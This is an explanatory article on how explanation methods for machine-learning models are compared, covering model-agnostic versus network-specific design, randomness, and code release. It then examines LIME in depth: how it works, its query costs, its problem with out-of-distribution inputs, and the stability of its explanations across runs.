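# Criteria for comparing explanation methods: model-agnostic or network-specific, random or deterministic, and whether code and datasets are released

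## What the three criteria mean and where they come from

A machine-learning model learns from past examples how to turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a decision to lend. Many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine so many learned numbers that nobody can follow how they produce a given output. An explanation method, or explainer, produces a human-readable account of either a trained model as a whole (a global explanation) or one of its outputs (a local explanation). Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers since the mid-1990s. Surveys sort them by the form of the explanation, the type of data, and three practical criteria: whether the explainer works on any model or only on one kind, whether it uses random numbers, and whether its code and datasets have been released.

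### Explainers and the access they need

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an 18-year-old with a high-school education and an income of 15,000. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) uses small cases like this to illustrate the forms an explanation can take. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its effect on the output. In the paper's example of a refusal, age scores 0.8, income 0.0 and education −0.2, so age contributed most to the refusal, income had no effect and education counted slightly against it. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree or a linear formula, that an explainer fits to imitate the complicated one. The applicant could read a rule from a surrogate tree, for instance that the bank refuses people under 40 who earn less than 30,000 and have at most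 a bachelor's degree.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have received a different output. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had an income above 40,000 and at least a bachelor's degree. Researchers call a counterfactual recourse when it tells a person what to change. Not every counterfactual does this usefully. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that a borrower can pay back an existing loan before reapplying but can do nothing about being too young.

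Who can produce such explanations depends on access to the model. A consumer group outside the bank has at most black-box access, meaning it can submit applications and read the decisions. The bank's engineers have white-box access, meaning they can also read the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), its gradients (how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly) and its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes). An explainer that uses only inputs and outputs is general, or model-agnostic, and works on any model. An explainer that uses the internals of one kind of model is model-specific, or network-specific if the model is a neural network.

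Much of the literature also uses "black box" for any model that people cannot understand, even one whose weights are all open to inspection. This second meaning causes some confusion, because the bank can have white-box access to a model that is still called a black box.

### The summary table of 2018

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), presents the three criteria together. A table in the preprint lists 54 methods, one per row, covering work from 1994 to 2017. Each row gives the method's name, the problem it addresses, the form of its explanations, and the kind of model and data it handles. The table also has five yes-or-no columns. The Examples column marks papers that print a sample explanation, and the other four cover the three criteria.

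| Column | What a tick means | Ticks among 54 methods |
|---|---|---|
| General | The method "can be generalized for every black box", because it uses no peculiarities of the model | 20 |
| Random | The explanation requires "any kind of random perturbation or permutation of the original dataset" | 12 |
| Code | The source code is available | 12 |
| Dataset | The datasets used in the experiments are available | about 42 |

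Guidotti and colleagues give no totals, so we counted their ticks to fill in the right-hand column. Data are available far more often than code, and all twelve methods with code also have data. A likely reason is that many authors test on public datasets collected by others but have to publish their code themselves. Five of the 20 general methods have code, compared with seven of the other 34, so generality makes little difference to whether code is released.

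The journal version, *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), splits the table into four and enlarges it to 77 rows, which cover 74 distinct methods because three appear twice. The totals above therefore apply only to the preprint. In the journal version, five methods have a tick in every column, up from two. Of these five, GoldenEye and FIRM measure feature importance across a whole model, while LIME, Anchors and LORE explain single outputs.

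### How to read "General" and "Random"

Both columns are easy to misread. A method presented as a tool for neural networks can still be model-agnostic. The standard example is Trepan, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996 to turn a trained network into a decision tree. Trepan submits inputs to the network, records the outputs, and grows a tree that reproduces them. At each split it picks the feature test that best separates the recorded outputs, and it tracks how closely the tree matches the network so far. Trepan can have the network label any number of further inputs, so even the splits near the bottom of the tree are based on plenty of data, unlike those in a tree learned from a fixed dataset. Trepan never uses the network's weights or activations, so it would run unchanged on the bank's model, whatever that model was.

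Of the 20 methods with a tick under General, eight, including Trepan, are listed in the table as tools for neural networks or for tree ensembles (models that pool the votes of many decision trees). Guidotti and colleagues give these methods the tick because they use the model only as an oracle. They contrast them with a hypothetical explainer for random forests that relies on a measure of distance between trees, and so could not be applied to a neural network.

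The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods is older than the word "agnostic". Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that draw a boundary between classes) called a method pedagogical, which corresponds to model-agnostic, if it learned only from the relation between inputs and outputs. They called it decompositional, or model-specific, if it analyzed the model's internal structure.

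A tick under Random means that the method alters data at random, for example by adding noise to records or shuffling a feature's values among them. Its explanations can still be nearly the same from run to run if it averages over enough random records.

A blank in the column does not mean that a method is deterministic. The method by Krishnan and colleagues (1999) has no tick, yet it searches for typical inputs by genetic programming, which mutates and recombines candidates at random. Two more blanks are harder to defend even under the survey's own definition. The Model Explanation System uses a Monte Carlo algorithm, which draws random samples, and the journal version of *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* describes random perturbations of the input values in the visual tool Prospector. The definition also differs between versions. In the preprint's legend, the explanation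 must *require* a random perturbation or permutation, while in the journal's legend it is enough that the method performs a perturbation, and permutation is not mentioned. Because the column misses some random draws and does not measure their effects, it is best used as a prompt to look for them.

### Generality and randomness vary separately

Four well-known methods fill all the combinations of general or network-specific with random or deterministic.

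| | Random | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | LIME fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs on random variations of one input | Occlusion slides a patch over an image and compares the outputs |
| **Network-specific** | SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of one input | Grad-CAM weights the activations of one layer by gradients |

Here, a method is deterministic if it gives the same explanation every time it is run with the same model, input and settings. Occlusion is deterministic in this sense, even though a larger patch gives a different map.

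The 2018 table also has entries in all four combinations. Eight methods have ticks under both General and Random, twelve under General only, four under Random only, and 30 under neither. Twelve of those 30 are recipes for building an understandable model from scratch, so generality hardly applies to them. Among the 42 methods that explain an existing model, 8 of the 20 general ones use random data, against 4 of the 22 others. The two properties are logically independent but tend to occur together, plausibly because a general explainer gets information about a model only from the inputs it submits, and random variation is an easy way to produce many of them. Inputs can also be produced without random draws. ICE plots, for example, move one feature through a series of values and trace the output for each record.

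### Stability, robustness and faithfulness

Randomness matters to the refused applicant mainly because it affects run-to-run stability, which is how closely explanations agree when the same explainer runs again on the same model and input. Stability is poor if the bank runs its explainer twice and income comes out as the main reason the first time and existing debts the second. A deterministic explainer is perfectly stable in this sense by definition. A random one can repeat its explanation if the bank fixes the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that every run uses the same draws. But that explanation is still arbitrary, because a different seed might have produced a different reason. Drawing more samples addresses the cause of these differences. In their notes on LIME, Sokol and Flach accept that the differences may vanish as the number of samples grows without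 limit, but object that nobody had established how many samples are enough.

Robustness to small input changes compares explanations of two slightly different inputs, say two applicants whose incomes differ by 10. Bodria and colleagues measure it with the quantity

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where x is the input, e(x) is its explanation, and x′ runs over the inputs close to x. The ratio is the change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, and L(x) is the worst case nearby. A low value means that similar applicants get similar explanations.

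A deterministic explainer can still be unstable under small changes to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) summarizes attacks on gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM, in which a tiny change to the input barely affects the prediction but substantially changes the attribution. This happens because many networks compute a function made of a great many linear pieces, each with a constant gradient. A small step across the border between two pieces barely changes the output but switches the gradient to a new value.

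Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Bodria and colleagues use a test for attributions that removes the features rated important one after another and correlates their scores with the resulting drop in the model's performance. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Fidelity is the usual measure for surrogates. Guidotti and colleagues compute it like accuracy, but use the outputs of the model being explained as the correct answers.

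A stable explanation method can still be unfaithful. A method that gave "income" as the reason for every refusal would be stable from run to run and robust to any change of input, but useless for explaining a model that decides by postcode. A method that is faithful on average can also be unstable, because sampled estimates can center on the right value and still vary widely around it.

The vocabulary is not settled. Bodria and colleagues use "stability" to mean robustness to input changes. Sokol and Flach call that property consistency, and reserve "stable" for repeated runs on the same input. A claim that an explainer is stable therefore means little without the author's definition.

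### The criteria in later surveys and checklists

Later authors kept the criterion of generality, replaced the yes-or-no question about randomness with a measurable quantity, and mostly dropped the criterion about data.

Sokol and Flach propose that every explainer should come with a fact sheet. Their sheet replaces the single General column with three levels: explainers for any model, for a family such as linear models, and for one type such as decision trees. A separate entry records whether the explanation draws on the model's behavior, its internal parameters or a dataset. For randomness, they want the sheet to report the variance of the explanation over repeated runs. Their sample sheet for LIME lists the available implementations and identifies a source of randomness in the software. The standard program sorts numerical features into bins and later turns the bins back into numbers by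 drawing a value at random from each bin. Released code is therefore useful for more than convenience, because someone who reads only the method's description could miss such a step.

The survey by Bodria and colleagues extends the 2018 one and shares several of its authors. Its summary table for tabular data keeps the column for agnostic or specific and the one for code, which now has links instead of ticks, but drops the Random and Dataset columns. The authors still mention randomness among the aspects of evaluation and fix the seed in their own LIME experiments, but the table no longer shows which methods are random. By our count, 21 of the 31 methods in the table have a code link, a much higher share than in 2018. This is not clear evidence that researchers now release code more often, because the survey concentrated on recent papers with a usable implementation. Availability can also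 change after publication. Trepan, for example, had no tick for code in 2018 but has a link in 2021.

Some labels also changed, and the later table is the less reliable one. It lists Trepan as specific, with the comment that Trepan is tailored for neural networks, and does the same for DecText and the Combined Multiple Model procedure, both of which had a tick under General three years earlier. It also lists layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as agnostic. LRP passes a relevance score backward from a network's output, layer by layer, until each part of the input has a share. The journal version of *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* puts LRP in a group of methods it describes as never generalizable. LRP needs access to the inside of whatever model it explains, so the consumer group, with its black-box access, could not run it. The newer label has some support, because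 LRP's inventors presented the idea for nonlinear classifiers in general. Anyone choosing an explainer should check what the method takes as input before trusting a label in a table.

Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, start from the needs of companies that must explain automated decisions. They draft an "ID card" for explainers, to be compared with a second card that describes what the person receiving the explanation needs. The ID card has entries for agnostic or specific and for source code. It also has separate entries for three properties that tend to be lumped together as "stable": fidelity, consistency across similar inputs, and stability, which they define as the extent to which the explanation depends on randomness. The card records whether the explainer needs the model's training data to run, but not whether outsiders can obtain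 the data from the original experiments.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use feature attribution, but don't present it as an agreed standard. Under it, a study should state whether it treats the model as a black box or uses its gradients. If the method samples, the study should report the number of samples, the seeds and the variance. It should also give at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, although the suggested stability measures mix robustness to input changes with variance. The checklist is meant to let another researcher reproduce an attribution from the same inputs and model, but no item covers the release of code or data, so a study could report every item without releasing anything an outsider could run.

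## Why LIME treats every model as a black box

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is probably the best-known general explainer. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Knab, Marton and colleagues counted more than 21,000 papers that had cited it by January 2025 in *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input.

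### How LIME explains one output

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognize. For a text these are its distinct words, and for an image they are superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels that look alike.
2. Make N altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A row of ones and zeros, z′, records which parts remain in the copy z.
3. Submit each copy to the model and record the output f(z), for instance the probability of the predicted class.
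4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original input x.
5. Fit a small linear model g that predicts f(z) from z′. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
6. Read off the coefficients of g. A positive coefficient means that the part raised the output.

The weight in step 4 comes from the kernel

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has weight 1, and the weight falls toward 0 as the copy moves away from x. A larger σ lets distant copies count for more. Step 5 minimizes the weighted loss

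L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

summed over all the copies, with a limit of K on the number of nonzero coefficients. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME first selects them with Lasso, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. Only step 3 involves the model, and it uses nothing but outputs.

Suppose a model rates the three-word review "Food not bad" positive with probability 0.8. LIME's text program would draw 5,000 random copies by default, but to keep the arithmetic short we use each of the eight possible copies once. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the program's distance for a text with s of its d distinct words removed is 1 − √(1 − s/d), and its default width corresponds to σ² = 0.125. Removing one of the three words gives a distance of 0.184 and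 a weight of 0.76.

| Copy | Model's output (invented) | Weight | Output of the fitted g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food not bad | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| not bad | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Food not | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Food bad | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Food | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| (empty) | 0.60 | 0.0003 | 0.04 |

The fit gives g = 0.04 + 0.01·food + 0.49·not + 0.19·bad. "Food" hardly matters and "not" matters most. Although "bad" is a negative word, its coefficient is positive, and deleting it from the review does lower the output, from 0.8 to 0.4. LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, reported the same pattern in a companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), which explained how a recurrent neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." Both "not" and "bad" had positive weights because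 the network's positive rating depended on the two words together.

The kernel width strongly affects the coefficients. If all eight copies counted equally, the coefficient of "bad" would be −0.05 instead of 0.19. Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient of "came" in one document also changed sign, from negative at a width of about 0.1 to positive above 0.2 (the default is 0.25). They know of no principled way to choose the width. The weights also depend only on how many words are missing, so deleting "not", which reverses the meaning, counts as no bigger a change than deleting "Food".

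### The argument for general explainers

The companion paper argues for keeping the explanation separate from the model. Developers can then use the most accurate model available, even if people can't interpret it. They can also suit the form of the explanation to its audience, perhaps a few weighted words for a customer and a decision tree for an analyst. The explanation can also use different features from those the model uses. Many text models compute with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but LIME can still explain their outputs in terms of the words in the text.

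The paper's other two arguments are that treating models as black boxes makes them easier to replace and to compare. Suppose the bank had explained refusals with a method for tree models, even an exact one, and then replaced its random forest with a neural network. The method would not run on the network, and the loan officers would have to learn to read a new kind of explanation. With LIME, the engineers send the queries to the new model and the officers see the same kind of chart as before. The bank can also run both models on the same applicants before it switches. If income dominates the forest's charts and postcode dominates the network's, the bank has a reason to look more closely at the network.

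Much of this case is against building only models that people can read, not against network-specific explainers. A bank that explains its networks with gradients is just as free to choose an accurate network, but it can't switch to another type of model, or compare with one, without changing its explanations. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021), a survey for practitioners, lists switching and comparison as advantages of model-agnostic methods. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) adds that no single model is best for every task, so an organization will probably have several types to explain, and that skill in reading one kind of explanation carries over between them.

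Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people compare models, using participants recruited online who had no expertise in machine learning. The participants chose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the raw posts, including header words such as "Posting" and "Host" that have nothing to do with religion. The other had learned from a cleaned version. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). After seeing explanations of six posts, most participants picked the classifier that did better on the web pages. A simpler general explainer, which deletes the most influential words one at a time, also helped them, though less than LIME did. Both classifiers were support vector machines, so the experiment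 doesn't test comparisons between different types of model. Such comparisons add the risk that g fits one model well and the other badly, in which case the charts may differ for reasons that have little to do with the models.

Generality matters most to people who can only query the model, such as the consumer group outside the bank and most users of commercial language models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, call model-agnostic methods the only viable option for closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. An explanation based only on queries can be as good as one that uses the model's internals. Galinkin cites a proof that a LIME variant for continuous data and SmoothGrad, which uses gradients, give the same explanation on average if both draw their noise from the same Gaussian distribution.

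Ribeiro and colleagues concede that some legal or ethical settings may require an exact explanation, which an approximation cannot provide, and that users' corrections are easier to build into a model whose workings are visible.

### The cost in queries

A basic gradient explanation needs one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradients. LIME needs a forward pass for every altered copy of the input. If, for example, a forward pass takes 10 milliseconds and a backward pass takes 20, the gradient method takes 30 milliseconds, while LIME with 1,000 copies takes 10 seconds, more than 300 times as long. Processing the copies in batches would narrow the gap.

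Measured times vary widely with the model and the data. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than 3 seconds on a laptop to explain an output of a 1,000-tree random forest using 5,000 copies, but around 10 minutes to explain one from Inception, an image network. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) reports 0.028 seconds with 50 copies and 0.113 seconds with 500 on COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants' records. *SSplain* (2025) reports about 28 seconds for a retinal image and about 0.2 seconds for small pictures of digits or clothes. The bank could therefore explain every refusal quickly with LIME. A pathology laboratory could not easily do the same, because its slide scans contain billions of pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) notes that LIME's hundreds of forward passes per case limit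 its use on such scans, which users have to cut into tiles.

Querying commercial language models also costs money. Liu and colleagues calculate that explaining 50 examples on GPT-4o, with 1,000 queries per example, would cost more than $100. If the explanations are used to shorten a prompt and save money, they could cost more than they save.

Their remedy is to run LIME on a cheaper model and use the result to explain the expensive one. For each task, they first run a statistical test on a sample of inputs to check that the cheap model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of explanations made on the expensive model. Then, for each input, they proceed only if both models give the same answer. In experiments with 12 language models, the cheap explanations kept over 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost. For LIME on GPT-4o, the average saving was nearly ninefold on sentiment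 analysis but only 3.4-fold on multiple-choice questions. The two checks don't rule out a mismatch, since two models can give the same answer for different reasons.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Switching features off can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. If LIME changes an applicant's age to 18 but leaves 20 years of employment in place, the bank's model must score an applicant who cannot exist. Sarpong and Commey count the distribution of altered inputs among the five choices that determine what an attribution means, and LIME's users often leave that choice to the software. The same problem arises with text, and Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that altered inputs should still resemble the training data. Earlier tests of explanations typically deleted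 words or replaced them with fixed values.

The clearest evidence comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), in which Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The network began to label the photographs as crossword puzzles, mazes and cartons, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Once a quarter of an image was black, the network's predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture. The researchers then ran LIME with eight different fill colors. The regions it ranked highest agreed between colors hardly more than randomly chosen regions would, and deleting them changed the network's predictions no faster than deleting random ones.

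Jain and colleagues describe two remedies. Retraining the network on partly masked images greatly reduces the bias, but only the model's owner can do that, and the result is a different model. The other remedy works for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each as a separate token. LIME can drop a patch's token, so there is no fill color to choose, but this requires changing how the network runs and therefore more than black-box access.

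Another approach, inpainting, fills the gaps with realistic content and leaves the model unchanged. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, first tried eight simple fill colors on a photograph of a band-aid, and LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important region. When they used LaMa, an inpainting network, LIME ranked the band-aid first. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, LaMa's images scored 6.7 and LIME's usual fill scored 30.5. An older inpainting network did worse than the usual fill, scoring 56.5. LaMa also sometimes repainted the removed object, guided by traces left at the edges, so the researchers had to widen the holes by a few pixels. Their method takes longer than plain LIME and is less stable.

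Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, correct the model's confidence on altered inputs rather than changing the inputs themselves. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. They found substantial calibration errors on altered tables and images. Their correction, ReCalX, rescales the probabilities by an amount that depends on the share of features switched off. It preserves the ranking of the classes, so the model's decisions stay the same. For ResNet-50 with blacked-out regions, it cut the largest calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. Across four image models, it also made LIME's explanations 12 to 23% less sensitive, on average, to tiny changes in the input. ReCalX needs only the model's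 class probabilities and some labeled examples, so LIME can still treat the model as a black box.

Plain LIME's surrogate is faithful when it imitates the model's outputs on strange inputs, because the model does produce those outputs. But the refused applicant wants to know how the model treats real people, and its outputs for impossible ones may be a poor guide.

### A surrogate too simple for the model

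Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two ways the surrogate can fall short. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express the reason for a prediction. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no set of superpixels explains the label, because the tone covers the whole image. Second, the model may be so nonlinear, even close to the input, that no linear formula describes it. "Food not bad" is a mild case, since the effect of "bad" depends on whether "not" is present.

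They reply by measuring how well g fits the copies and showing the result to the user. In the worked example, g accounts for about 64% of the weighted variation in the model's outputs, so its coefficients should be treated as rough. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measures the weighted fit on 1,200 altered copies of each image and takes it into account when interpreting the LIME map. A user who finds a poor fit can try a richer surrogate, such as a quadratic formula or a tree, but it will be harder to read. A good fit is not sufficient either, because g can closely match a model's unreliable responses to black squares.

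There is good evidence that LIME works on simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten words for any review, so the correct explanation was known. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, with enough altered copies of the text and a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word in a linear text model is approximately 1.36 times the model's own coefficient multiplied by the word's value in the text. They also proved that for small decision trees, the words the tree uses get large coefficients and the rest get small ones. These results rule out basic errors in the method, but they are weaker evidence that it works on deep networks, for which nobody has a list of correct explanations to check against.

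### How general LIME is in practice

LIME accepts any model, but its first two steps need a separate design for each kind of data.

| Data | Parts | What switching a part off means |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Distinct words | Delete the word everywhere or put a placeholder in its place |
| Images | Superpixels | Fill the patch with its average color or with gray |
| Tables | Columns, with numbers usually sorted into bins | Draw another value from a distribution or insert a reference value |

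These designs affect the result. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes LIME as highly sensitive to how the software divides the image, to the kernel width and to how it alters the patches. Tables add another difficulty because drawing realistic values requires some knowledge of the data. The consumer group could query the bank's model as often as it liked and still not know which incomes are typical of the bank's applicants.

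Knab and colleagues sort LIME's known problems into five classes and list 48 variants meant to fix them. The right-hand column below is our count from their list, and a variant that addresses several problems is counted more than once.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Variants that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Locality | The copies do not represent the model's behavior near the input | 11 |
| Fidelity | The surrogate does not match the model | 23 |
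| Interpretability | Users cannot easily understand the explanation, or it does not suit the data | 13 |
| Stability | Explanations change between runs or after small changes to the input or the model | 20 |
| Efficiency | Explanations take too long | 3 |

Fixing one of LIME's problems can make another worse. For example, sampling closer to the input may take more time. Few variants target efficiency, perhaps because faster hardware also improves speed but can't improve a poor surrogate.

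Many of the fixes also limit where LIME can be used. Only nine of the 48 variants are listed as working on all three of text, tables and images. Most of the others handle one kind of data, and some have been tried only in one field, such as healthcare. Knab and colleagues could not confirm every claim that a variant works broadly, because some variants have no public code.

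## What happens when LIME is run again on the same input

Suppose the bank uses LIME twice to explain the same refusal. The model, the applicant's data and the settings stay the same, but LIME draws a new random set of altered copies of that data. The fitted coefficients therefore change slightly, and the list of reasons can change too. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) call this the most frequent criticism of the method.

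### Where the variation comes from

LIME fits its surrogate to a random sample of altered copies of the input, so a run that draws a different sample gives slightly different coefficients. It would not need to sample if it could submit every possible copy to the model. "Food not bad" has only eight copies, and a fit that uses each of them once always gives the same coefficients. But the number of copies doubles with each additional part, so an image with 20 superpixels has 1,048,576, and the possible values of a numerical column such as income can't be fully listed. The spread of a coefficient over many runs shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of copies sampled, so halving the spread takes four times as many copies.

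Selecting only the top features magnifies these small changes. For example, two features might be candidates for the last place on a list of five, with coefficients that would be 0.20 and 0.18 if LIME used unlimited copies. With 1,000 copies, each coefficient varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two errors are independent, the weaker feature ranks higher in about 24% of runs, and the applicant then reads a different fifth reason, although neither coefficient has changed by more than a few hundredths. With 10,000 copies, this happens in about 1% of runs.

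In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) observed LIME's explanations changing between runs on a standard medical dataset that describes 569 breast tumors by 30 features. They trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell benign tumors from malignant ones, with about 95% accuracy. They then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, using 1,000 randomly altered copies per run and keeping the top five features each time. Only three features consistently made the top five, and their order varied. Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability to the random copies and to LIME's use of Lasso to select features, because Lasso tends to pick irrelevant features early.

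The kernel width also affects how much the explanation changes between runs, because copies with tiny weights add almost nothing to the fit. For numerical features, Stadler and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−d²/2κ²), with the distance d in standard deviations and a default width κ of 0.75√m for m features. A copy one standard deviation away in every feature then has a weight of 0.41. At half the default width, its weight is 0.03, so most copies have little effect on the fit. Narrowing the neighborhood to make the explanation more local therefore makes it less stable, unless the number of copies increases.

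The 2023 paper *GLIME* traces LIME's instability to these small weights. Implementations of LIME usually fit the surrogate with a penalty that pulls all coefficients toward zero. When the weights are tiny, the penalty outweighs the model's outputs, and LIME needs many more copies before the coefficients settle. *GLIME* builds the weights into the sampling, so that LIME draws mostly nearby copies and counts each of them fully.

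In the worst case, a coefficient changes sign between runs. Stadler and colleagues point out that, with a small sample or a narrow neighborhood, LIME can show the same feature raising the output in one run and lowering it in the next. One loan officer could then tell the refused applicant that a long employment history helped, while another could say that it hurt.

### How researchers measure stability

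The simplest measure is selection frequency, the share of runs in which a feature appears in the explanation. It shows which features LIME selects consistently, but not their order or the size of their coefficients.

The Jaccard index compares two lists by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either list. Two identical lists score 1, and two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. Zhou and colleagues compute it separately for the top feature, the top two and so on, because comparing only the full lists would hide changes of order. In 20 runs of LIME on a tumor, the average index was 0.61 for the top feature and 1.0 for the top two. The same two features therefore ranked highest in every run, but their order sometimes changed. An average of 0.61 over all pairs of runs means that one feature ranked first in 15 runs and the other in 5.

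Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two indices, each ranging from 0 to 100, in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. Two lists of five features that share four score 80 on this index but 0.67 on the Jaccard index, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

The second index, the Coefficients Stability Index, compares the size of the coefficients across runs. Each run gives a 95% confidence interval for each feature's coefficient. The index is the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, averaged over the features. Wide intervals can overlap even when the coefficients differ greatly, so a high score does not guarantee that the bank would report similar coefficients each time. For example, coefficients of 0.1 and 0.4 count as agreeing if each has a margin of 0.2.

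Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a case much like the bank's. They trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, on 20 features of people who had applied for loans at several Italian financial institutions. They then ran LIME ten times on one applicant whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer, keeping seven features. With suitable settings, the explanations agreed closely. The main reasons for the classification were a good credit bureau score and no months with unpaid installments in the past year, which makes financial sense. With a badly chosen kernel width and penalty, each run gave a different explanation. Computing both indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, so a bank could easily run this check for a disputed decision.

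The researchers had reduced the data to 20 features partly because, on a model with 100 features, LIME gave nearly all of them similar, low importance. In so many dimensions, the nearest and farthest copies are almost equally far from the original, so the kernel can't distinguish the nearby ones. A new sample also changes the ranking most easily when features have nearly equal importance.

Kendall's W measures agreement on the whole ranking. For m runs that rank k features,

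W = 12S / (m²(k³ − k)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. It ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Suppose three runs rank income, debts and age as 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so S is 8 and W is 0.44. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, used W to compare 200 explanations of the same house-price prediction. Agreement was very low when LIME used fewer than about 200 copies, and it rose quickly as the number grew. Because W ignores the size of the coefficients, they also used a second index, which measures how much each feature's rank varies and gives important features more weight.

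### Fixing the seed or drawing more copies

Fixing the seed makes every run use the same random draw, including its error. In the example of the two competing features, there is still a 24% chance that the seed puts the weaker one ahead, and if it does, every run with that seed repeats the mistake. A bank could also try several seeds and keep the one whose explanation looks best. Agreeing on the seed before anyone sees the results would prevent this.

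If a program sets the random seed only once, at the start of the day, the copies it draws for an applicant depend on how many explanations it has already produced. To reproduce a single explanation, the bank has to reset the seed for each applicant and record the software version and settings.

Drawing more copies reduces the error, but the running time grows in proportion. Zhao and colleagues used LIME to explain why Inception V3, an image network, labeled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". Their computer could process only about 100 copies in 20 seconds, and three runs with that many copies gave noticeably different explanations. At that speed, a run with 1,000 copies takes over three minutes, and repeating it ten times to check stability takes over half an hour.

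### S-LIME's test for when to stop

It is hard to know in advance how many copies are enough. Zhou and colleagues designed S-LIME to decide this during the run. Lasso adds features to the surrogate one at a time. At each step, it picks the feature most strongly correlated with the residuals, which are the part of the model's outputs that the surrogate does not yet explain. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still beat the runner-up if the program drew new copies. The test succeeds if

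ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z · √(2s²/n),

where ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the two estimated correlations, s² is the variance that a single copy contributes to their difference, and n is the number of copies. Z sets how strict the test is and equals 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The factor 2 is there because both the present sample and the imagined new one are noisy.

If the test fails, S-LIME uses the lead to estimate how many copies it needs. Let z be the lead divided by √(2s²/n). The new number of copies is n(Z/z)², and the selection starts again. If z were 0.8 with 1,000 copies, S-LIME would increase the number to about 4,200. If two features had equal effects, S-LIME would keep drawing copies forever, so the user sets a maximum number.

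Besides the tumor example, Zhou and colleagues explained a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its input is 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, or 600 numbers. The table gives the average Jaccard index over 20 runs.

| Features compared | Tumor: LIME | Tumor: S-LIME | Patient 1: LIME | Patient 1: S-LIME | Patient 2: LIME | Patient 2: S-LIME |
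|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
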